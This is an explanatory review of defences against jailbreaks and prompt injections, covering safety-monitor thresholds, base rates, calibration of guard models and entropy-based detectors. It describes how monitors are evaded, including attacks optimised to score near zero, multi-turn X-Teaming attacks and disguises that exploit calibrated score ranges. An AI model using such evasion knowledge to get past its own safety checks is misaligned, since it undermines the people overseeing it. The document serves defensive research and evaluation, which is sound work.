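# Uncertainty-aware and dynamic defences against adversarial prompts in language models

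## Safety monitors, thresholds and adversarial prompts

A safety monitor scores a language model's prompts, answers or internal activations for harm, and can trigger a block or a review when the score is high. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model break its rules. The simplest monitor blocks anything that scores above a fixed threshold. Uncertainty-aware defences also take account of how unsure the monitor or the protected model is, so that a doubtful prompt can go to a stronger check before the system decides whether to block it. Dynamic defences change the monitor, its rules or its threshold during use.

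### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The two main kinds of adversarial prompt are jailbreaks, which target the model's own safety training, and prompt injections, which target an application that runs on the model. A jailbreak tries to elicit content that the developer trained the model to refuse. *SoK*, a survey of injection attacks (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), divides an application's input to its model into a system prompt from the developer, a message from the user, and data such as web pages, emails or tool output. The model should follow the developer and the user, and treat the data only as material to work on. An injection succeeds when the model treats the attacker's text as an authoritative instruction. It is direct if the attacker types it into the user's message, and indirect if the attacker places it in a page or email that the model later reads.

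Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said since late 2025 that developers can contain the problem but not solve it.

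Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but neither category contains the other. Text that makes a customer-service bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though nothing in it is harmful. A disguised request for forbidden content, sent to a model with no system prompt, is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no application to subvert. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that an injection can also carry a jailbreak. The injection gets the attacker's words into the model's context, and the jailbreak then loosens the model's restrictions. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and usage is still inconsistent.

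A jailbreak usually asks for something forbidden, even when the request is disguised. An injected sentence may be one that the user could legitimately have typed, and is an attack only because it appears in an email or a web page. A monitor that sees such a sentence without its source has little evidence of an attack.

### Where the monitor sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys external monitors, which it calls jailbreak guardrails, and sorts them partly by when they intervene. A monitor on the prompt can stop an attack before the model generates anything. One on the answer has to wait for the model, but it can check whether the output is actually harmful. Some monitors use internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text, so they need access that outsiders do not have for closed models. Others check the whole conversation, because an attacker can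 spread one request over several harmless-looking turns. Many monitors are guard models, which are language models or fine-tuned text classifiers.

Wang and colleagues tested two guard models, Llama Guard and WildGuard, on prompts and on answers, using nine attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden result, which averaged 23.7% without a guard. Llama Guard lowered it to 22.7% when reading prompts and 22.5% when reading answers, while WildGuard lowered it to 14.3% and 15.8%. The choice of guard therefore mattered much more than whether it read prompts or answers, at least for a target that already refused most of the attacks without a guard. Reading answers also added delay.

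### The two kinds of error

A monitor gives each prompt a score *s* and flags the prompt when *s* is above a threshold *t*. The monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses.

Suppose a monitor gives five attacks scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.84, 0.62 and 0.35, and five harmless prompts scores of 0.71, 0.48, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 misses one attack and flags one harmless prompt, so both error rates are 20%. At 0.8 there are no false positives, but the monitor misses two attacks. At 0.33 it catches every attack but flags two harmless prompts. Because the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Every monitor has two useless settings, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point between them.

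Catching the last few attacks can mean many more false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. The most accurate, a fine-tuned version of the text model DeBERTa, caught 98.4% of injections at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and more than 99% at a threshold that flagged 5%. Accepting five times as many false alarms therefore raised detection by at most 1.6 percentage points.

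Those figures depend heavily on which harmless prompts the tester uses. At its default threshold, the same detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that discussed security, system prompts or instructions. In one training run, on a wider set of such borderline prompts, about 63% of the harmless ones scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Moving the threshold hardly helps with these errors, because the wrongly flagged prompts score as high as the attacks the detector is most confident about.

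*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks detectors catch at a 1% false positive rate, but notes that it set each threshold on the same harmless examples it used for the evaluation. This makes the detectors look better than they would in deployment, where an operator has to set the threshold in advance using old traffic, and new traffic may differ.

### When attacks are rare

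Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on the base rate, the share of all prompts that are attacks. If 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, a monitor that catches 95% of them catches 950 and misses 50. The other 999,000 prompts are harmless, and the table shows how many of them the monitor would flag at two false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are attacks |
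|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 1,949 | 48.7% |

At a 1% false positive rate, then, about 9% of flags are real attacks, and at 0.1% about 49% are. The share of flags that are real is the monitor's precision. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When attacks make up a tiny share of prompts (*b*), precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate (*f*). Even a monitor that caught all 1,000 attacks would have a precision of only 9.1% at the 1% false-positive rate, so an operator who wants trustworthy alarms has to reduce false positives.

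This problem arose in computer security long before it did in language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of alarms were real. Axelsson expected that at lower precision the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms altogether. His base rate was an assumption, but later measurements also found few real attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a working security centre with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between two and thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. About half of the alerts correctly matched a rule but concerned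 activity with a legitimate business reason, so they were not mistakes in the narrow sense.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors for language models. Shire and Kim calculated that the precision of their DeBERTa detector would fall from 89% to 7% if the number of harmless prompts per attack rose from 9 to 999. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined monitors for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen non-attack about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, that monitor still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

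A developer can honestly report a monitor's error rates and still leave an operator with no idea how many of its alarms will be real. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains that the false negative rate is calculated only from attacks and the false positive rate only from harmless prompts, so neither changes when attacks become rarer.

How much precision an operator needs depends on what happens when a prompt is flagged. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests that a callback before a large bank transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. In the example of a million prompts, a monitor that operates at the 1% rate and blocks every flagged prompt turns away more than ten harmless prompts for each attack it stops, which few services would accept. If the monitor instead sends flagged prompts to a slower and better check, about 1% of traffic needs the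 extra work.

### Static defences and two ways to depart from them

In a static defence, the developer fixes the monitor's weights, rules and threshold before deployment, and every prompt gets the same test. The detectors in PIDS-Bench are static. Each takes a single piece of text as input, keeps no record of earlier requests and gets no feedback from the model it protects.

An uncertainty-aware defence uses the monitor's uncertainty as well as its score. Suppose a developer trains five copies of a monitor and averages their scores, and two prompts both average 0.8. All five copies give the first prompt about 0.8, while four give the second 0.95 and one gives it 0.2. A static defence with a threshold of 0.5 blocks both prompts. An uncertainty-aware defence might block the first and defer the second, which means sending it to a larger model or a person. This helps only if the monitor's uncertainty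 tends to be high on the prompts it gets wrong. A defence that deferred only middling scores, for example, would block all of Shire and Kim's harmless prompts with scores above 0.9. The defence therefore depends heavily on whether the scores are calibrated, that is, whether the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

A dynamic defence changes its threshold, rules or weights during use. Many papers call this "adaptive", a word also used for attackers, and the literature uses "dynamic" in at least three senses. A useful test is to ask what could change the verdict if the same prompt arrived twice.

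Sometimes "dynamic" means only that a system uses more computation on hard inputs. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way, for inference whose depth varies. A monitor of this kind might clear an obviously harmless prompt with a small classifier and call a large guard model for a difficult one. If uncertainty triggers the extra computation, the defence is uncertainty-aware. It is not strictly dynamic, however, because the rule for allocating computation stays the same, so the same prompt gets the same treatment each time.

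Other defences adjust the threshold according to a user's history. For example, the threshold might start at 0.8 and drop to 0.5 after several suspicious requests. A prompt that scores 0.6 would then pass at the start of one user's session but be blocked late in the session of another user who had made such requests. The monitor's weights are the same for both users, and the lower threshold applies only to the one who made the suspicious requests.

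"Dynamic" can also refer to updates after deployment. The developer retrains the monitor on recent attacks, adds a rule or resets the threshold, which may change the verdict on a given prompt for all users. These updates take hours or weeks, whereas a session limit can tighten from one message to the next.

Wang and colleagues use "dynamic" in yet another sense, for defences that alter the input before judging it, for instance by rephrasing the prompt or scrambling some of its characters. Such a defence can run for years without any change to its rules. A claim that "dynamic" defences work better is hard to assess without knowing which sense is meant.

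### Drift and the adaptive attacker

The usual reason for changing a monitor is distribution shift, or drift, which is a change over time in the prompts it receives. Users may bring new topics, write in other languages or paste in other kinds of document. Shire and Kim simulated a shift of subject by testing their detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text. A detector based on DistilBERT, a small text model, caught over 99% of attacks in the first three fields but 43.5% in programming. On legal text it flagged about 25% of harmless prompts, though that figure varied widely between training runs. A static detector's performance can decline in this way over months even if nobody tries to defeat it.

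An adaptive attacker designs or revises attacks to defeat a particular defence. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this attacker searches for a prompt that the guardrail allows but that still draws a harmful answer from the model. Drift does not target the monitor's weaknesses, so it may do a lot of harm, a little or none, whereas an adaptive attacker finds those weaknesses and keeps exploiting them. The average false negative rate is therefore a poor guide to safety, since the attacker's prompts are not a representative sample.

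If a monitor misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting at least one past it in 14 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Real attempts are not independent. Variations on one bad idea tend to fail together, which lowers these chances, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise them. A prompt that gets past the monitor must also overcome the model's own training. Still, a high failure rate may not reassure the defender much. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of distinct submissions to two public injection contests achieved their aim.

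After ordinary drift, a developer can label a sample of recent prompts, retrain the monitor, and reasonably expect next week's traffic to look like this week's. Retraining is less reliable against an adaptive attacker, who will then target the retrained monitor. How quickly the attacker adapts depends on what they can learn, and NIST distinguishes attackers with full knowledge of a model, including its weights, from those with almost none.

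Many published scores do not cover attackers who adapt to the detector. Shire and Kim state that their attacks come from a fixed distribution and receive no feedback from the detector, so the 98.4% detection rate measures performance against an attacker who does not adapt. The choice of test attacks can also make scores misleading. Damianakis and Psounis found that participants in LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people adapted their attacks, favoured mechanisms that curated benchmarks under-represent.

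Wang and colleagues included X-Teaming, an attack in which cooperating language models plan a conversation and adjust it as it goes. It succeeded against the unguarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 91% of cases. Gradient Cuff reduced the success rate to 64%, but with each of the other guardrails the attack still succeeded in 85% to 97% of cases.

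## Calibrated confidence in guard models

An uncertainty-aware defence needs a score that separates doubtful prompts from clear ones. If the operator wants to weigh the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm, the score should also work as a probability, so that nine in ten prompts scored 0.9 are harmful. Many guard models produce a number between 0 and 1, but it has to be checked before it is treated as a probability. Most of the guard models that researchers have tested are not calibrated in this way.

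### From logits to a probability

A guard model built on a language model gives its verdict as text, usually a single word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before producing each token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to get a probability from these. It takes the logits of the two verdict words, *z*ᵤ for "unsafe" and *z*ₛ for "safe", ignores all the others, and normalises:

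*p* = exp(*z*ᵤ) / (exp(*z*ᵤ) + exp(*z*ₛ)).

If a guard model assigns logits of 3 to "unsafe" and 1 to "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is *p* = 0.88. This probability depends only on the difference between the logits, here 2, which equals the log odds of "unsafe", ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Calculating *p* this way requires access to the logits, which many commercial moderation services do not provide.

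In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model grade a prompt's maliciousness with a number instead of a verdict word, then read the probabilities of all the possible grades. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 9 and the model puts 50% on 9, 30% on 8 and 20% on 5. The weighted average is 7.9. In a second query, the model grades how benign the same prompt is. If that average is 3.1, the method subtracts it from 9 to get 5.9, then averages 5.9 with 7.9 to get 6.9. The default threshold is the middle of the scale, 4.5, so the method blocks this prompt. The experiments used a scale of 0 to 100.

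With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the target, SelfGrader lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 10.0% to 1.3%, with a false positive rate of 1.9%. Removing the benign query raised the false positive rate to 29.3%, while removing the malicious query raised the share of attacks that got past the guard from 13.0% to 48.5%. SelfGrader also reduced the success rate of X-Teaming to zero. Gradient Cuff reduced it to 1% in the same experiment, but Wang and colleagues had measured 64% for that defence, so results against this attack vary greatly between set-ups. Zhang and colleagues call their score calibrated, but their main experiments measure attack success and false positives, not whether a grade of 69 out of 100 corresponds to a 69% chance of harm.

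### What calibration means

A monitor is calibrated if, for every score *p*, a fraction *p* of the prompts with that score are harmful. Researchers often describe calibration in terms of the monitor's confidence in its verdict. For example, a score of 0.10 is a verdict of "safe" with confidence 0.90, and a calibrated monitor's verdicts at that confidence are right 90% of the time.

Few test prompts share exactly the same score, so researchers group them into bins of similar confidence. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

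ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |acc(*m*) − conf(*m*)|.

Here *n*ₘ is the number of prompts in bin *m*, *N* is the total, acc(*m*) is the share of verdicts in the bin that are right, and conf(*m*) is their mean confidence. Suppose a monitor scores 100 prompts at 0.95, of which 80 are harmful, and another 100 at 0.10, of which 10 are harmful. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.15 in the first bin. It is zero in the second, because the monitor is 90% confident that those prompts are safe and 90 of them are. Each bin holds half the prompts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

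A low ECE does not make a monitor useful. If 30% of test prompts are attacks, a monitor that gives every prompt a score of 0.3 has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish attacks from other prompts. ECE also depends on the number of bins, which ranges from 5 to 15 across papers, so small differences between papers mean little. Since ECE is an average, it can also hide a few very confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts how often a guard model is wrong with confidence above 90%.

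### Good ranking, poor probabilities

A monitor can rank prompts well and still be badly calibrated. Ranking measures such as AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score, for example, would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25. This would keep the order and the detection rate at any given false positive rate the same, but calibrated scores would become miscalibrated.

Lek and colleagues found this difference between real guard models. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text best on average, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1% for its largest version. Their own LLaDA-Guard reached 92.7% but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 8.8% against 13.8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was also slightly higher at the standard threshold of 0.5, at 84.9% against 82.8%. LLaDA-Guard compares its estimates of how likely the text would be if it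 were unsafe and if it were safe. Lek and colleagues argue that a model trained to account for the whole text relies less on a few suspicious words.

Extreme scores can damage ranking as well. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that outputs only a label with one that reasons before its verdict. In the reasoning model, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, presumably because the reasoning had settled the verdict before the model produced it. No threshold can separate prompts with the same score. Limiting false positives to 1% cut the reasoning model's detection rate by about 90%.

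An operator can also try to estimate whether a guard model's verdict is correct without using the model's own confidence. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained separate models to predict this from only the input and the verdict. It tested three guard models on 13 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn. The guard models were right in 58% to 69% of cases on average. The best correctness model separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, but none of the correctness models had an ECE below 20.6%. An operator could use these estimates to choose which verdicts to check first, but they would give a misleading picture of how often the guard model was right.

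### Correcting the scores

Post-hoc calibration corrects a guard model's scores without retraining it. The common methods all change the log odds but differ in what they fit and what data they need.

| Method | What it fits | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number that divides the log odds | Labelled prompts |
| Platt scaling | A slope and an intercept for the log odds | Labelled prompts |
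| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function from old scores to new ones | Labelled prompts, usually more of them |
| Contextual calibration | A shift of the log odds, based on the output for a meaningless input | No prompts, but control of the guard model's input |
| Batch calibration | A shift of the log odds, based on the average output | Unlabelled prompts from the target traffic |

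Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a number *T*. The developer chooses the *T* that makes the true labels of a validation set most probable. With *T* = 2, log odds of 4 become 2, and a score of 0.98 falls to 0.88. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign, so every score stays on the same side of 0.5. Temperature scaling can therefore reduce a guard model's overconfidence but cannot correct a bias towards "safe".

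Platt scaling can correct both problems, because it replaces log odds *x* with *ax* + *b*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, log odds of −1 become 0.5, and a score of 0.27 rises to 0.62. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of harm. Suppose equal numbers of validation prompts score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 50%, 70% and 60% of them, respectively, are harmful. The last two percentages are out of order, so the method pools those groups, and the new scores are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.65. Because isotonic regression assumes less than Platt scaling about how scores relate to harm, it overfits a small validation set more easily.

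Contextual calibration estimates a guard model's bias toward one label by giving it an input with no content. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a single space, it assigned "safe" a probability of 90.5%. The method divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input, then rescales the results to sum to one. This raises an "unsafe" probability of 20% to 70%, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. Batch calibration does the same with the average output over a batch of real prompts. It works badly if the batch is mostly harmful or mostly harmless, because it corrects for that imbalance as if it were bias.

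None of these methods can reverse how a guard model ranks two prompts by score, although isotonic regression can give them the same score. If the model scores an attack below a harmless question, the attack will not score higher than the question after correction.

### How well calibrated guard models are

An early systematic study by Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Six of the models could judge prompts, and their average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. All nine could judge answers, with average ECEs from 11.4% to 28.0%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection for testing attacks.

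Most guard models were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence between 90% and 100%. The three versions of Llama Guard usually erred towards "safe". On one mixed set of prompts, the original version flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones and missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Single words also strongly affected predictions. Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, but gave the word "unsafe" alone an 18.2% chance.

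Calibration was worse under attack. On HarmBench prompts that jailbreak methods had altered, the six models had calibration errors of 34.9% to 69.3% (mean 50.8%). Judging the answers to those prompts gave smaller errors, of 12.1% to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the prompts more than they change the answers.

Overconfidence does not explain all of this calibration error. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the altered prompts, 34.9%, and an F1 score of 92.8%. That F1 score means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures refer to the same prompts and labels, more than half of WildGuard's ECE must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

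The corrections helped only modestly. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied them to the other datasets. This lowered Llama Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% and left Llama Guard 3's unchanged at 16.1%. Fitting on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better, lowering Llama Guard's error on that source from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature. For answers, temperature scaling was usually the best of the three methods tested, though it made MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model, worse.

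Contextual calibration gave four of the six models their lowest average error on prompts, and it reduced the mean error on jailbreak prompts from 50.8% to 43.9%. The gain depended on the mix of prompts. For Llama Guard 3, the error fell on five datasets but rose from 13.9% to 28.3% on OpenAI's moderation data (69% harmless prompts) and from 14.5% to 21.7% on ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts (87% harmless). The correction pushes scores towards "unsafe", so it suits a test full of harmful requests much better than ordinary traffic.

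Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, so any predicted probability of harm below 100% counts as miscalibration. Contextual calibration lowered WildGuard's calibration error from 6.3% to 0.1% on one of these datasets, the HarmBench requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on the moderation data. Batch calibration raised the error on the HarmBench requests from 6.3% to 30.6%.

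Later measurements show much lower calibration error after correction. In 2026, *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a paper about passing uncertain inputs to a larger guard model, evaluated 18 guard models from four families on 10 benchmarks. Their ECE ranged from 6% to 28% before correction. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling or temperature scaling reduced it to below 2.5% in most cases.

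The starting errors resemble those in the 2024 study, so the results differ mainly in how much correction reduced them. This may be partly because isotonic regression and Platt scaling can remove a bias towards "safe", which temperature scaling cannot, but the fitting data probably matter more. A correction works well when new prompts resemble those it was fitted on, and the high errors in CorrectGuard came from datasets that the models had never seen. The 2.5% figure is therefore best read as what correction can achieve on prompts similar to the fitting data.

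Developers can also improve calibration during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to judge paraphrases consistently, which reduced the ECE of two Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one benchmark but still left it between 23% and 29%. *UniGuard* (2026) tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on development data would let a guard model decide the intended share of cases on unfamiliar kinds of input. With calibration-aware training, the model decided 73% to 78% of cases on three new benchmarks. Without it, the model decided only about 40%, which was much further from the intended share.

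### The same score at a different base rate

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does, and a probability that is correct for one mix is wrong for another. If *b*₀ is the share of attacks in the calibration data and *b* the share in use, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected score *p*′:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*₀)/*b*₀ × *b*/(1 − *b*).

Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on data that is half attacks, and the monitor gives a prompt a 0.9 probability of being an attack. The odds are 9 to 1, and because attacks and harmless prompts were equally common in the data, those odds come entirely from the prompt. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack in deployment, the odds before seeing the prompt are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two odds gives 9 to 999, so the chance that this prompt is an attack is about 0.9%.

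| Score calibrated on data that is half attacks | Chance of an attack when one prompt in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 90.9% |

An overconfident guard model gives many of its mistakes scores between 0.99 and 1, and almost all the useful distinctions between its scores lie in that range. A guard model whose scores are nearly all exactly zero or one cannot make these distinctions.

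The correction subtracts the same amount, 6.9, from every prompt's log odds, so the ranking of prompts does not change. An operator who sets the threshold directly from a false positive rate does not need the correction, but one who sets it by weighing the harm of each kind of error does. Suppose letting an attack through is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt. Blocking is then worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. An operator who treated the raw scores as probabilities would block every prompt scoring above 0.048, but the correct threshold on the raw score is 0.98.

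The formula requires an estimate of how common attacks are, which operators often lack. To convert their model's score to a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe text are equally common, but they acknowledge that the real ratio is often unknown. The formula also corrects only for a change in the proportion of attacks, so attacks and harmless prompts must each still score as they did in the calibration data.

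### Confident and wrong

A monitor's confidence can stay high even when it is no longer accurate. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) studies monitors that read embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. When a developer updates the model, its embeddings change, but a monitor trained on the old ones stays the same. The researchers trained a simple classifier to sort online comments into toxic and harmless, then simulated an update by perturbing the comments' embeddings.

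The classifier's AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than guessing, while its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. The paper gives two sets of figures for expected calibration error, which rises by more than 20 percentage points in both. The classifier can be confident when wrong because its verdict depends on the sign of a weighted sum and its confidence depends on the sum's magnitude. Random noise can flip the sign without reducing the magnitude.

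Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as tiny, about one degree of rotation. But by their formula, Gaussian noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings differently. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary updates break monitors, but better evidence that an operator who watches only average confidence could miss a complete failure that labelled examples would reveal.

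No attacker was involved in that experiment, but the jailbreak results from 2024 show that deliberate changes to a prompt can also produce large calibration errors. Calibration is also an average over a population of prompts, and an attacker can change that population. Suppose a calibrated monitor gives 10,000 prompts a week a score of 0.05, and 500 of them are harmful. An attacker finds a disguise that also scores 0.05 and sends 5,000 more harmful prompts. Now 5,500 of the 15,000 prompts with that score are harmful, or 37%. The base-rate formula does not correct this error, because it assumes that attacks still get the same scores as before.

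## Uncertainty as a sign of attack

Some defences treat uncertainty as evidence of an attack. They rely on jailbreaks making the protected model less certain, or making two monitors disagree when they usually agree. This works only if attacks change uncertainty more than unusual but harmless prompts do.

### Whose uncertainty

Researchers use "uncertainty" for at least three quantities. The first is the monitor's uncertainty about its label, which is greatest when its score is near 0.5. The second is the protected model's uncertainty about its next token, which is greater when probability is spread more widely over the possible tokens. The third is disagreement, the gap between two monitors' scores for the same prompt.

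Monitors can disagree about a prompt even when each monitor and the protected model are confident. Suppose one monitor scores a prompt at 0.02, another scores it at 0.90, and the protected model assigns 99% probability to beginning its answer with "Sure". All three are fairly confident, but the monitors' scores differ by 0.88.

The monitor's uncertainty is a poor sign of a targeted attack, because an attacker can push the score far past the threshold. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a preprint mostly about drift, Leong (2026) examined 18 attacks optimised against a DeBERTa classifier. The classifier gave them scores of about 0.01, so a defence that deferred only scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would have let them all through.

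### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Token entropy measures the protected model's uncertainty about a single token. If the model gives the *i*-th token in its vocabulary probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

*H* is 0.39 when one token has 90% of the probability and two others have 5% each. It is 1.10 when all three are equally likely, and zero when one token has all the probability.

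A model may be unsure how to phrase a refusal but certain that it will refuse. Semantic entropy ignores such differences in wording. The defender samples several answers to one prompt, groups those that mean the same, and computes

*SE* = −Σ_c *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is, in the simplest version, the share of answers in group *c*. If six of ten answers refuse and four comply, *SE* = 0.67. If all ten refuse, *SE* is zero, however varied the wording.

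Semantic entropy is also zero if all ten responses comply, so it cannot by itself detect a jailbreak that works every time. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes research projects attempted by AI systems, including one on detecting jailbreaks with semantic entropy. Its list of expected pitfalls includes attacks that force consistent harmful answers and difficult harmless prompts that draw inconsistent ones.

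### Entropy in the first ten tokens

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, built SENTRY, a detector based on the protected model's uncertainty. They expected a safety-trained model to be confident when it answers an ordinary question or refuses a plainly harmful one. They expected a jailbreak to make the model less confident by leading it into text of a kind it rarely saw in training.

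SENTRY has the model generate ten tokens, taking the most probable one each time, and computes −ln *p* for each. The paper calls this entropy, though it uses only the probability of the chosen token. SENTRY then deletes each token in turn and measures how much the sentence's meaning changes, using the similarity of averaged word vectors. Dividing these changes by their sum gives weights *w*ᵢ that add up to one, and the final score, TokenSAR, is

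TokenSAR = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (−ln *p*ᵢ).

For example, an answer might have three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The values of −ln *p* are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so TokenSAR is 1.13, compared with 0.80 for an unweighted average. TokenSAR is higher because the token with the largest weight has the lowest probability.

The main experiment used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks for each protected model. The table gives the mean of the middle half of the scores for six of the eight models.

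| Protected model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

Jailbreaks scored much higher than other prompts on the Llama models and Mistral. On Vicuna, they scored slightly lower than harmless prompts, which Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute to its weak safety training. No jailbreak succeeded on Falcon3.

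SENTRY flags any prompt that scores above the 75th percentile of harmless prompts. Setting this threshold requires no examples of attacks, but about a quarter of harmless prompts will trigger an alarm. For Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every attack with a precision of 72%, which implies about 19 false alarms among the 100 prompts that were not attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.5%. SENTRY could therefore select prompts for a further check, but it could not block prompts by itself in ordinary traffic.

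SENTRY's F1 score on Llama 3 8B was 0.84, against 0.63 for a small version of Llama Guard 3. The comparison favours SENTRY, because both systems saw only ten tokens of each answer and, as the paper notes, Llama Guard needs much more text. For Llama 2, the unweighted average of −ln *p* did as well as TokenSAR, so the weighting does not always help. In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, SENTRY's F1 scores on attacks were 0.77 to 0.82 for the Llama models and Mistral, but 0.59 for Vicuna and 0.35 for Falcon3.

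No attack in these tests targeted SENTRY. Rubenbauer and colleagues assume that attackers will not optimise prompts to keep entropy low, and they list this assumption as a limitation.

### Predicting semantic entropy in one pass

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer each prompt several times. Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, sample answers only during training. They cluster these answers and compute an entropy score that also accounts for safety, then train a probe, a small neural network, to predict that score from the protected model's activations. In use, the probe needs only one pass over the prompt, before the model generates anything.

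The safety weighting matters because plain semantic entropy gives similar scores to consistent refusal and consistent compliance. With the weighting, a high score no longer indicates uncertainty alone.

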